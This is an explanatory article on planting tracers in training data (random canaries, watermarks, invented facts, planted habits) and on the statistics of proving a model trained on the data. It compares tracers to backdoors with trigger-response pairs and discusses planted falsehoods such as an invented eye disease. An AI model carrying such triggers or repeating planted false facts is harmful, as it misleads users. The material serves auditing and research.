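# Harmless tracers in training data: how to find out which models were trained on which data

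## What a tracer in training data is

A tracer is a harmless feature that someone adds to data so that training on the data leaves a detectable trace in the model. It can be a random string, an invented fact, an imperceptible change to a set of images, a statistical bias in word choice, or a small habit such as ending answers with a question. Developers of large AI models seldom disclose all their training data, and a tracer gives other people a way to find out from the finished model whether it was trained on the marked data.

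Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, describe a simple case. A news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article it posts online. One article gets 456-844-200. Later a company releases a language model, and the publisher wants to know whether that article was in the training data. The publisher measures how probable the model makes 456-844-200, does the same for a large random sample of the billion possible numbers, and ranks the results. Nothing in the article makes one number fit better than another, so if the true number ranks near the top, the model very probably trained on the article. Because the publisher drew the number at random, it also knows the risk of a false alarm. If the model did not train on the article, the true number lands in the top hundredth of the list about one time in a hundred.

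### Tokens, loss and access

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1 has a loss of zero, and the loss grows as the probability falls. To score a whole string, an auditor averages the loss over its tokens.

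Suppose that each digit of the publisher's number is one token. A model with no information about the number gives every digit a probability of 1/10, for a loss of about 2.30 per digit. If training on the article raises the probability of each correct digit to 1/2, the loss per digit drops to 0.69. Over nine digits, the probability of the whole number rises from one in a billion to one in 512. Real effects are usually much weaker, so auditors often repeat the tracer. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, append the same random string to every document in a collection, then compare the model's average loss on it with the loss on random strings they never used.

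All of this assumes that the auditor can see probabilities. White-box access means having the model's weights, as with an openly released model, and allows any calculation. Grey-box access means seeing only token probabilities, usually through a provider's programming interface. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, note that OpenAI and Google both offer token probabilities, though not for every model, and that providers may restrict them in future. With black-box access, the auditor sees only answers. The publisher could then feed in the article and check whether the number appears in the answer, or estimate its probability by sampling many answers, which takes many more queries. These terms are not used consistently, and Wei and colleagues call their test black-box although it needs token probabilities.

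### What each stage of training leaves behind

Data enters a model's training at several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes pretraining, midtraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, with an extra stage for long documents. What a tracer can leave in the model depends a good deal on the stage at which it enters.

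In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, and any one document makes its own wording only slightly more probable. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran the official midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on 50 billion tokens. Midtraining is a shorter continuation of pretraining on selected data. From each of 7,814 matched pairs of documents, they randomly chose one to include. A single exposure to a new document raised the log-probability of its tokens by 0.0221 on average, which makes each token about 2% more probable. For scientific papers that they inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. Much of the early effect faded as training went on, but 89% of the average effect left at the end of the stage survived fine-tuning,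 preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning uses far less data. The model learns to imitate example answers, picking up their format, manner and some of their wording. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open recipe, used about nine million samples at this stage so that later rewards could refine the model's behaviour rather than teach it from scratch. Wording from this stage also tends to last. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found that most examples memorised in fine-tuning stayed memorised after reinforcement learning.

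In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of training on the developer's reference answers. A reward model (a second model that scores answers) or an automatic checker grades them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. In experiments by Pappu and colleagues on small code-completion models, the final model rarely reproduced data used to train the reward model, and the risk of it reproducing data from the reinforcement stage itself was low. Copying was more likely with preference tuning that uses no separate reward model, where the developer trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly shapes a model's style, so an auditor of this stage should plant a habit rather than a specific string of text.

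That is a fair default, but newer evidence complicates it. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tracked false statements that models made while reasoning their way to a correct final answer. The reward applied to the whole transcript, including the false statements. On multiple-choice questions, the models' recall of those statements rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for unrewarded false statements. The rise was almost the same when the model had retracted the statement a moment later.

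Most of these results fit a rough rule that a training stage leaves traces of the text whose probability it raises. In pretraining that text is the document, in fine-tuning it is the example answer, and in reinforcement learning it is whatever the model wrote and got rewarded for. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) report a finding that fits less well in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They prompted open models with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and got back near-copies of fine-tuning data and also of prompts from reinforcement learning, which reinforcement learning doesn't directly make more probable. This may be partly because developers increasingly put such material into earlier stages as well. The rule is provisional, since *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a review, found little research on how memorised text carries through reinforcement learning.

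The remaining route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs or judgments of another, the teacher. When the student trains on the teacher's answers, training raises the probability it gives to that text, and a habit that runs through the answers can pass to the student. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, planted the habit of asking a follow-up question so that it would pass on in this way. Barbero and colleagues point out that wording can pass on too, when a teacher repeats pieces of its own training data to a student whose developer may never have used the original files.

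### What counts as a tracer

Researchers have no single name for these marks. They use "canary" for a specific planted item, and also speak of "data watermarks" and "radioactive data". *SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of dataset auditing, calls methods that alter the data before release "intrusive" and separates them from methods that test unaltered data. The word "tracer" comes from *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020), which compared its marked images to the radioactive markers that doctors use to follow a substance through the body.

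An ordinary watermark identifies the image or text that carries it, but it isn't necessarily a tracer, because a model trained on that data may not retain it. Sablayrolles and colleagues argue that regular watermarking leaves no usable trace after training, since nothing in training makes an image classifier retain a pattern that doesn't help it tell cats from dogs. They therefore had to use marks that the classifier would learn. Some text watermarks do carry over into models trained on the text, so they also work as tracers.

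A tracer has a different purpose from a fingerprint in a model's weights, which the developer adds to recognise copies of the model later. Someone placing a tracer controls the data but has no say in the training.

Two models can also resemble each other without anyone planning it, for example by favouring the same stock phrases. Such a resemblance may support a suspicion, but it is hard to say how often two unrelated models would share the phrases, because nobody chose them at random from a list of alternatives. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction, and allow incidental style to corroborate a planted marker but never to replace it.

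Tracers most closely resemble backdoors, which are hidden links between a trigger and a response. In the classic attack on image classifiers, an attacker adds a small patch to a few training images and changes their labels. The trained model then gives the attacker's chosen label to any image with the patch. Some tracers work the same way. Chen and colleagues, for example, use a rare marker in a document as the trigger and a short run of emoji as one of the responses. Such a tracer differs from an attack in what the trigger makes the model do. The good intentions of whoever planted it are not enough to make it harmless, because other people may discover the trigger.

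### What "harmless" requires

A mark is harmless if training on the marked data does not make the model worse at its normal work, the mark does not visibly damage the data for human users, and the model does not acquire a behaviour that somebody could exploit.

Early work on marking image datasets judged harm by accuracy. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (2022) counts a mark as harmless if accuracy on ordinary inputs falls by less than a small amount, ζ. A backdoor can pass that test easily, because ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) warns that such marks could introduce serious new risks, and proposes making the triggered errors unpredictable so that an attacker can't control them.

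Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Watermark*, replied that an unpredictable error is still an error. They measure harm on the images that the owner uses to check for the mark. Their "harmful degree" is the share of those images that the marked model misclassifies, and the relative version subtracts the share that an unmarked model misclassifies. If the marked model gets 95 of 100 such images wrong and an unmarked one gets 5 wrong, the harmful degree is 0.95 and the relative figure is 0.90, even if accuracy on all other images is unchanged. Their own method instead makes the marked model correctly classify some hard images that an unmarked model gets wrong.

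The tracer of Sablayrolles and colleagues does well on the other two conditions. The changes to the images are invisible unless someone amplifies them, every label stays correct, and the classifier's accuracy changed by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

Language models are harder to judge, since many of their answers have no correct label to compare with. An invented fact is a good test of the definition. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) made up an Argentine dessert called Heritage Pie, which contained pheasant, okra and papaya. They continued training a seven-billion-parameter model on data that included 1,000 documents about the pie, then fine-tuned it to answer questions. When asked about the pie, the model gave the planted details 76.5% of the time. This is a convenient black-box test, but a positive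 result means the model has told somebody something false.

Cui and colleagues defend the method by arguing that visitors to the web page can't see the planted text, so it affects only unauthorised scrapers. This defence leaves out the model's users, who scraped nothing but could be misled. The harm to them depends on the planted fact. Hardly anyone will ask about a pie that doesn't exist, though a question about traditional Argentine desserts might bring it up, and believing in it would do little harm.

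Bixonimania is an eye condition, supposedly caused by computer screens, that Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented to see whether AI systems would recognise a fake. According to Smithsonian magazine, a user who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids to ChatGPT might have been told about bixonimania. A worried person could get this answer by asking an ordinary question, without knowing the name, and people act on such answers. The harm to the user is the same whether a chatbot gets such a claim from training or from a web search.

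An invented fact can count as harmless if a model is unlikely to mention it when answering ordinary questions and nobody would be worse off for believing it. Heritage Pie meets both conditions, but not by much. An invented illness doesn't meet them, and neither would an invented drug interaction or court ruling, however well it worked as a tracer.

### Who runs the test

Four kinds of auditor recur in this field. The first is the data owner, such as the publisher with the numbered articles, who wants to know whether a model was trained on its collection and often also has to convince a judge. The owner can prepare its data before release but usually has no access to the model's internals. Chen and colleagues consider a close variant, in which a customer or outside auditor wants to check that a provider is keeping its promise not to train on users' private uploads.

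Benchmark makers publish test questions for comparing models, and they worry about contamination, which is the presence of those questions or their answers in training data. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers, which makes its score a poor measure of its ability. Benchmark makers want developers to filter the questions out, and to be able to tell when they haven't.

The model provider sells access to a model and suspects that a competitor has trained another model on its answers. The provider can shape those answers but can't control what the competitor does with them. *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) treats this as a dispute between a "victim" and a "suspect", in which the victim has watermarked its model's output and holds the secret key.

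A laboratory checking its own pipeline is in the easiest position because it has the weights and the training records. Sometimes it can also afford to train a second model without the data in question, which no outsider can do for a large commercial system. The laboratory wants to know whether its filters worked, whether text from one model has leaked into the training of another, and at which stage a piece of data got in.

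## When a positive test proves that data was used

An auditor measures something, such as a model's loss on a string, and has to decide whether the result is unusual enough to justify an accusation. The auditor usually starts from the null hypothesis that the developer did not train the model on the data. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the auditor accuses a developer whenever the p-value is 1% or less, the false positive rate is at most 1%, so the test wrongly flags no more than about one in 100 models that never trained on the data. The detection rate is the share of models trained on the data that the test correctly flags. A test with a low detection rate misses some developers who used the data, but an unknown false positive rate is a worse problem because nobody can then judge how strongly a positive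 result supports an accusation.

### The argument against membership inference

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. In the simplest version, the auditor computes the model's loss on the item and answers yes if the loss is below a threshold. The method needs no tracer, so it would suit an owner whose articles have been online for years. Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference can't prove anything about a large commercial model.

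Their first premise is that a convincing accusation needs a known, low false positive rate. If a judge hears that a model has a low loss on an article, the judge also needs to know how often a model that never trained on the article would have a loss that low.

The second premise is that this rate is defined over models. "Not trained on x" is vague because the developer could have used any other data, including near-copies of x. To make it precise, Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who collects a dataset D that contains x, then flips a coin to decide whether to train on all of D or remove x first. The false positive rate is the probability, over the randomness of training, that the test flags a model trained on D without x.

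The third premise is that no outsider can produce such models. An outsider doesn't know the rest of D and usually doesn't know the training procedure. Even an outsider who knew both couldn't afford to train another large model. So the outsider cannot find out the false positive rate, and by the first premise the accusation fails.

Auditors often estimate the false positive rate by running the test on many documents that the developer cannot have used, perhaps because the documents are newer than the model, and counting how many it flags. This estimate uses a single model, whereas the true rate is the chance that the test flags one particular document, x, across the many models that could have been trained without it. Zhang and colleagues use a "bad model" to show how much the two can differ. Suppose that a model trained without x has, by luck, a loss of 0 on x half the time and 1 the other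 half, and always has a loss of 1 on every other document it hasn't seen. The test flags any loss below 0.5. It never flags the other documents, so the estimated false positive rate is 0, but the true rate for x is 1/2. Testing more documents would not help, because the auditor has only one model and the loss on other documents doesn't vary as the loss on x does.

The example is contrived, but Banaei and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in real models. For OLMo 2 1B, they had a comparison that outsiders normally lack, a released model from the same training run without their inserted documents. Chance in training had little effect, since two official runs that differed only in data order gave unseen documents nearly the same log-probability per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 between them. The rest of the training data mattered much more. When Banaei and colleagues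 replaced 0.135% of the tokens with new documents, the log-probability of other documents, which neither model had seen, rose by 0.0243 on average, slightly more than the 0.0221 that a document gained from being in the training data itself. An auditor who doesn't know what else the developer used could easily mistake such a rise for evidence that the model was trained on those documents.

For fully open models, the third premise is weaker because an outsider might retrain a close comparison model. The obstacle is instead the low detection rate. With a false positive rate of 1%, Banaei and colleagues caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once. They did better with a separate threshold for each type of document, catching 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. These false positive rates are still averages over documents, because the experiment had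 only one model of each kind.

Membership inference still has uses. Researchers who train small models with and without an item can measure the error rate directly, and Zhang and colleagues accept the method for testing privacy defences. They object to using it as proof, and later work has mostly supported them. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), Ertan, Böge and colleagues raise a separate problem, that a developer could paraphrase a text before training on it. They conclude that membership tests are not enough on their own for copyright auditing. They also note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), an American case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

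### Drawing the tracer at random

An owner can't draw a fresh model at random, but can still bound the test's false positive rate by drawing the planted item at random. Let X be a set of candidate items and |X| the number of items in it. Before publishing, the owner draws x from X, with every candidate equally likely. After the model is released, the owner ranks all the candidates by loss, lowest first, and flags the model if x has rank k or better. Zhang and colleagues prove that the false positive rate of this test is at most k/|X|.

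The proof is short:

1. Take any model trained without x. Its losses put the candidates in some order. Since the draw of x had no influence on the model, the order would have been the same whichever candidate the owner had drawn.
2. At most k candidates can have rank k or better. There may be fewer if some are tied and the owner gives each of them the worst rank they share.
3. Each candidate had a chance of 1/|X| of being drawn, so the chance that x is one of those k is at most k/|X|.
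4. This holds for every model that training might have produced, and therefore also on average over all of them.

Because of the last step, the auditor doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model or what else was in the data. For the publisher's nine-digit identifier, |X| is one billion. If the true number ranks 1,000th, the p-value is 1,000 divided by one billion, or one in a million.

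The bad model does not break the guarantee here. Suppose there are 100 candidates, the model behaves oddly on one of them, and the owner requires rank 1. A false alarm happens only if the owner drew that candidate, which has probability 1/100, and the training run was unlucky, which has probability 1/2. The false positive rate is therefore 1/200, below the guaranteed limit of 1/100.

If the publisher scores only a random sample of M other numbers, the p-value is (1 + count)/(1 + M), where the count is how many of them score at least as well as the true one. The sample size therefore limits how low the p-value can go. With 9,999 other numbers, it can't go below one in 10,000, even if the true number scores better than all of them.

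An owner can also combine evidence from many files. In a method by Huang and colleagues, described in *RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the owner makes two slightly different versions of each file and publishes one at random. If the developer didn't use the files, the model's loss will be lower on the published version about half the time, and the chance of this happening on 15 or more of 20 files is about 2%. *RepoMark* extends the method to more than two versions of a program file by renaming a variable in it. The owner publishes one version at random, ranks it among the others by loss once the model is out, and adds up the ranks over all files. With the false positive rate capped at 5%, Qu and colleagues identified over 90% of the small code repositories that their models had trained on, compared with about 54% for the best earlier method.

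A text watermark can work on the same principle, with a secret key as the random draw. The key determines which words the watermark favours.

### Where the randomness can fail

The guarantee depends on x being drawn uniformly and on the model being independent of that draw unless the developer trained on x. Either condition can fail in ways that are hard to detect from the final p-value.

An owner who picks the identifier after seeing the model can search for a nine-digit number with a very low loss and then claim to have planted it. This search will find a number that ranks near the top for any model, even one that wasn't trained on the article, so the false positive rate is 100%. To rule this out, a judge needs evidence that the number was in the article before the developer collected the data, such as a dated copy held by a third party.

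A dated copy doesn't show that the owner drew the number uniformly, though. Suppose the first six digits encode the date of publication. A model may be able to work those out from the article without having trained on it, which leaves only 1,000 real candidates. The lowest possible p-value is then 1/1,000, and an owner who still assumes a billion candidates overstates the evidence by a factor of a million. Owners should therefore record both the number and how they drew it.

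A subtler failure is to try many keys and report only one. Suppose an owner tests 20 independent keys on a model that never trained on the data, each with a false positive rate of 1%. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. *ProxyGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem in a different kind of data audit. In 5,000 simulated trials, each with 20 invalid candidates, picking the best-looking one and reporting its original result gave a false validation 43.5% of the time. Testing the chosen candidate on fresh data cut that to 3.1%.

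A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so that each of 20 tests needs a p-value of 0.05% or less for an overall level of 1%. The somewhat less strict Holm method applies this threshold to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. It reduced the rate in the simulation to 2.4%. Either correction works only if the owner discloses every test, including those on earlier versions of the model. A p-value of one in a million from a planted number can still be convincing after many undisclosed tests, but a p-value of 1% cannot.

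The independence condition can also fail even when x really was drawn at random, because publishing x may change what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that the books could equally well have been about Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model will still assign a lower loss to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne", since the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. The rank test would flag this model even though the developer never trained it on the books. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) makes the related point that membership tests in general can give a positive result when a model was trained on similar content but not on the exact record.

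A meaningless string hidden in a web page's code largely avoids this problem, because people have no reason to discuss the string. Another site may still copy the whole page, including the string. A positive test then shows that the string reached the training data, but the developer may never have visited the owner's site.

### Comparing the suspect with other models

Some tracers have too few alternatives for the rank test to give a small p-value. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher model that only scores a student's answers. The teacher slightly raises or lowers its scores to favour certain habits, such as double quotation marks in code. Four such habits with two alternatives each allow only 16 combinations. Even if the teacher's owner drew the combination at random, the p-value could not fall below 1/16, or about 6%.

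Li and colleagues therefore rank the suspect among other models. They train M reference models without the marked scores, measure how closely each one follows the planted habits, and compute

p = (1 + number of references scoring at least as high as the suspect)/(1 + M).

The p-value is calculated as it is for a sample of random numbers, with whole models in place of the numbers. If the suspect model scores higher than all of 99 references, p is exactly 1%, so going below 1% takes at least 100 references. Li and colleagues trained 100 for each of two experimental settings, half on ordinary scores and half on scores that favoured unrelated habits. All eight marked models scored higher than every reference in their setting, which gives each a p-value of 1/101. The weakest marked model scored 6.60 on a scale that runs to 100, and the highest reference scored 1.50, but an even wider gap could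 not have lowered the p-value. That would have taken more references, and these two pools had already required about 36 million generated answers. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 reference models, whereas the publisher with the nine-digit number can reach it by scoring short strings on the suspect model alone.

The formula also assumes that an innocent suspect is exchangeable with the references, which means it is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1 models. This is reasonable in the experiment, because the references had the same architecture, training data and budget as the suspects. But in a real dispute, the suspect comes from another company with its own data and methods, and it may use double quotation marks for reasons unrelated to the teacher.

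Li and colleagues checked this in part by testing 40 unmarked models from other model families. None crossed the threshold of 1.15, though the closest scored 1.00. These models had a different starting point from the reference models but the same training data and recipe, so they were more similar to them than a competitor's model would be. Even with no false alarms in 40 tests, the false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7%. Unlike the random draw of a nine-digit number, the 1/101 for a suspect model of unknown origin depends on a judgment about how similar the models are, which an outsider can hardly check.

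### Many suspects, few of them guilty

A p-value of 1% does not mean there is a 99% chance that the model was trained on the data. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, five of which were trained on the data, and the test has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, the test flags 4.5 of those five models and about 10 of the other 995, so only about 31% of the flagged models were trained on the data. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the share rises to about 98%.

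The base rate, which is the share of guilty models among all those tested, matters just as much. Qu and colleagues compare their test to a DNA match, which is also probabilistic evidence, and note that an American civil court requires only a likelihood above 50%. The comparison is fair, but a 5% false positive rate doesn't by itself meet that standard. Among the same 1,000 models, a test with 90% detection and 5% false positives would flag, on average, about 50 innocent models and 4.5 guilty ones, so a flagged model would be guilty about 8% of the time. If other evidence had already put the probability of guilt at 50%, the same positive result would raise it to about 95%. A positive result is therefore much stronger evidence against a developer already under suspicion than against one found by testing every model on the market.

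The same arithmetic applies to an owner who tests many documents on one model. With the 3.8% detection rate that Banaei and colleagues measured and a 1% false positive rate, 79% of flagged documents would be true positives if half of the tested documents were in the training data. That share would fall to 17% if only 5% of the tested documents were in the training data, and to 0.8% if only 0.2% were.

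Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, reply most directly to Zhang and colleagues. They accept that the use of a single item cannot be proved for large models, and propose instead to control the share of errors in a whole list of accusations. Their method gives each candidate document a p-value by comparing its score with those of documents that the developer is known not to have used. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, in which the auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most α × k/m, and names the first k documents. On average, no more than a share α of the named documents should be wrongly accused. Liu and colleagues also estimate how many candidates were in the training data and use the estimate to rescale the p-values, so that they can name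 more documents. In one test with α set at 5%, 4.94% of the documents they named were wrongly accused, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method.

The guarantee holds if the known unused documents come from the same distribution as the unused candidates. Liu and colleagues achieved this by randomly splitting a benchmark whose answers they knew. For practical use, they suggest documents that are newer than the model or were never public, but those may differ from the candidates in ways that affect the loss. When Banaei and colleagues used Stack Exchange posts as the comparison for 13 scientific papers that the model had never seen, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

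When the documents are well matched, a single exposure again leaves little to detect. Banaei and colleagues also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to their matched documents, with α at 5%. Their basic score identified no training documents, even when half of the candidates were members. A refined score identified 54 out of 4,832, along with three false positives. So Liu and colleagues show how to control errors in a list of accusations, but their method needs a comparison set that is hard to obtain, and the list may be very short.

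### Getting the text back out

Besides random canaries and watermarks, Zhang and colleagues accept a third kind of proof, which needs no tracer. The owner can get the model to reproduce a long passage of the data. A summary doesn't count, because the model could have learned enough to write it from other pages about the work. Some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's summaries of their books, which have this problem.

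Extraction can also be treated as a rank test. Let P be the set of prompts the owner tries, and U the set of plausible outputs for those prompts. If a model that had never trained on the passage were about equally likely to produce any output in U, the chance of getting the passage from one of the prompts would be at most about |P|/|U|. For example, if the owner tries 1,000 prompts and the passage is 50 tokens long, with only two plausible choices at each token, there are 2^50 (about 10^15) possible passages, and the false positive rate is around one in a trillion.

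The prompt has to leave the answer open. After "1 2 3 4", almost any model will continue with "5 6 7 8", so U is tiny and the result proves nothing. Asking a model to repeat a string already in the prompt also proves nothing. Researchers therefore look for long, unpredictable passages and use prompts that are short or unrelated to the passage. Zhang and colleagues say that published extraction studies following these rules report no evidence of false positives. But nobody can measure U for ordinary prose, and real continuations are never equally likely, so the bound is a rough guide. Failing to extract a passage is also weak evidence that the model didn't train on it, since a model can train on a document without being able to recite it.

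With a planted random number, the owner knows the size of U. Suppose a model's training data never contained the number, and the model is given the article without it. If the model makes one guess per answer, each guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, however predictable the guesses are. If the publisher collects 1,000 answers and one contains the right number, the p-value is at most one in a million.

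## Dataset inference, a test for data that carries no mark

Most of the text and images that owners worry about went online before anyone thought of planting a tracer. Testing such data one document at a time rarely works, because a single document leaves very little to detect and nobody can bound the false positive rate for a large commercial model. Dataset inference pools evidence from many documents to try to make up for the weak signal. The auditor compares the model's behaviour on a suspect set, which the developer may have used, with its behaviour on a held-out set, which comes from the same source but which the developer cannot have used. If the model's behaviour shows stronger signs of training on the suspect set, on average, the auditor concludes that the developer used that set.

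In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) proposed the idea for companies that suspect a competitor of copying their image classifier. Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundaries away from the training images, so the model is slightly more confident about those images than about new ones, and a copy of the model inherits some of this confidence. For a simple linear classifier trained on 50,000 examples, they calculated that a guess about whether one example was in the training data would be right with probability 0.526, hardly better than a coin toss. A test on the whole training set would be wrong about once in 10^26 tries. Adding training data makes the guess about one example worse but doesn't weaken the test on the whole set. With real image classifiers, 50 training images were enough to identify a copy with more than 99% confidence.

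Dataset inference gains its power by averaging scores over many texts. Suppose training on a text shifts its score by a tenth of a standard deviation. A random training text would then look more familiar than a random new one only about 53% of the time. With 1,000 training texts and 1,000 new ones, the two average scores differ by about 2.2 standard errors, for a p-value of about 1.3%. With 5,000 of each, they differ by 5 standard errors, and the p-value is below one in a million.

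But averaging magnifies every other difference between the sets just as much. If the suspect texts are a tenth of a standard deviation easier to predict because they describe older events, 5,000 of them will produce the same tiny p-value for a model that was trained on none of them. Most disputes about dataset inference concern this problem.

### Scores for a single text

Dataset inference starts from membership scores, which measure how familiar a model finds a text. The simplest score is the loss, or the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. But a model also has a low loss on a standard copyright notice, whether or not it trained on that particular copy. Other scores try to separate familiarity from simplicity:

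- Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least predictable tokens, for example the lowest 20%. This ignores the easy words that any model would get right.
- The zlib ratio divides the perplexity by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, which is a rough measure of how repetitive the text is.
- Perturbation scores compare the text with a copy that has typos, synonyms or changed capitals. A model that trained on the text should prefer the original wording.
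- Reference scores compare the model's loss with that of another model that did not train on the text.

Researchers usually evaluate a score by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen training text as more familiar than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a score that always ranks them correctly gives 1.

By this measure, the scores are still weak. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. They matched training texts and new texts on vocabulary, and on quality and date where they could, and removed new texts that overlapped too much with the training data. As a check, they trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it got an AUC of 0.50. The best average AUC for a method that used the model was 0.68. Both the zlib ratio, one of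 the simplest scores, and a method that learns from labelled examples reached it. On pretraining text, the best scores that need no labelled examples averaged only about 0.6. Results improved from one billion to 13 billion parameters but were no better at 32 billion.

### How publication dates misled the tests

Earlier results had looked better. Min-K%, then a leading method, reached an AUC near 0.7 on WikiMIA, a popular benchmark for membership inference. WikiMIA used old Wikipedia articles as the training texts and articles written after the start of 2023 as the unseen texts.

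In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) checked this result on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The Pile is a public text collection with about 20 subsets, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and emails, and it has official training and validation splits. When both groups of Wikipedia texts came from the Pile, and therefore from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

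They then repeated the WikiMIA comparison, replacing the old articles with Wikipedia texts from the Pile's validation split. The AUC returned to about 0.7, even though the models had trained on neither group. Min-K% had been separating older articles from newer ones. A model trained before 2023 assigns low probability to the text of an article about a 2023 election because its training data contains nothing about the election. It assigns higher probability to an older article, even one it never trained on.

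Shi and colleagues measured how large such effects can be by deliberately mismatching their groups. The AUC of some scores changed by up to 0.42, and no score that works without labelled examples was robust to the mismatch.

### The procedure for language models

Maini and colleagues also found that no single score worked on every subset of the Pile. Their version of dataset inference therefore combines many scores and learns which ones to trust for the data in question:

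1. The owner supplies a suspect set and a held-out set from the same distribution. The auditor randomly splits each set into two parts, A and B.
2. The auditor computes 52 membership scores for every text. Many are close variants of one another. The auditor puts them on a common scale and tames the extreme values.
3. On the A parts, the auditor fits a linear regression that predicts 0 for suspect texts and 1 for held-out texts. The regression gives more weight to the scores that separate the two sets.
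4. The auditor applies those weights to the B parts, which gives one number per text, for up to 1,000 texts per set.
5. A t-test checks whether the suspect texts have a lower average than the held-out texts by more than chance would explain.
6. The auditor repeats the procedure with ten random splits and combines the p-values.

The auditor uses two parts to avoid testing a pattern on the same texts in which it was found. With 52 weights to adjust, a regression will find some difference between any two groups of texts, but a difference that arose by chance in part A shouldn't recur in part B.

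On the largest Pythia model, with 1,000 texts from each split, the p-value was below 0.1 for all 20 subsets of the Pile, and often below 10^-30. For more than half of the subsets, about 100 texts were enough. Detection was easier on larger models and on models whose training data contained duplicates. To check for false alarms, Maini and colleagues compared two unseen sets from each subset. They report p-values above 0.5 in every case in the text, but only above 0.1 in the chart's caption.

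A threshold of 0.1 is weak for an accusation. An auditor who checks 20 datasets that the developer never used should expect two false alarms, and has an 88% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. To correct for this, the auditor can divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005. Many of the results on the Pile would still pass easily, but a result of 0.08 on one dataset out of 20 is almost no evidence that the developer used it.

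The way the method combines its ten p-values makes it more cautious than the threshold suggests. The combined value is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀),

which can never be smaller than the largest of the ten. This protects developers, but it also makes the results on unseen data look cleaner than they are. If every one of the ten splits gave a suspicious p-value of 0.07, the combined value would be 0.52. The comparisons of unseen sets also used only half as much data, so they had less chance of picking up a slight mismatch.

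### Where would an owner get a held-out set?

The Pile includes validation texts that were set aside before anyone trained on the rest. An owner in a dispute seldom has a comparable held-out set, and the p-value is valid only if the suspect texts and the held-out texts come from the same distribution.

Comparing against articles that the owner published after the developer finished collecting data would repeat the mistake in WikiMIA. Zhang and colleagues discuss a more careful variant, which compares articles from just before and just after the model's cutoff date. Researchers tried this on OpenLLaMA, an open model, with scientific papers from the month before its cutoff and the month after. Simple classifiers couldn't tell the two groups apart, so the comparison looks fair. However, it can only detect training on papers from the month before the cutoff. If the developer had downloaded its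 papers a year earlier, the training data would include none from that month, and the test would find nothing even if the model had trained on thousands of older papers. Official cutoff dates are also unreliable, since some developers add newer material later.

Maini and colleagues suggest comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts, such as the versions of a chapter that an author kept private. Zhang and colleagues object that a finished chapter differs from a draft in quality, completeness and structure, so a model may predict it better without having trained on it. Publishing one of two finished versions at random would avoid this problem, but that method already uses a tracer.

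Their more serious objection is that publishing a text changes other pages that the model reads, as in the Harry Potter example. Other sites quote and review the printed chapter but not the drafts. To correct for this, an auditor would have to work out what the rest of the web would have looked like if the author had published a draft instead, and then train a model on that imaginary web.

How much this matters depends on the data. It could easily explain a positive result on a famous novel, but it is less likely to explain one on thousands of obscure support tickets.

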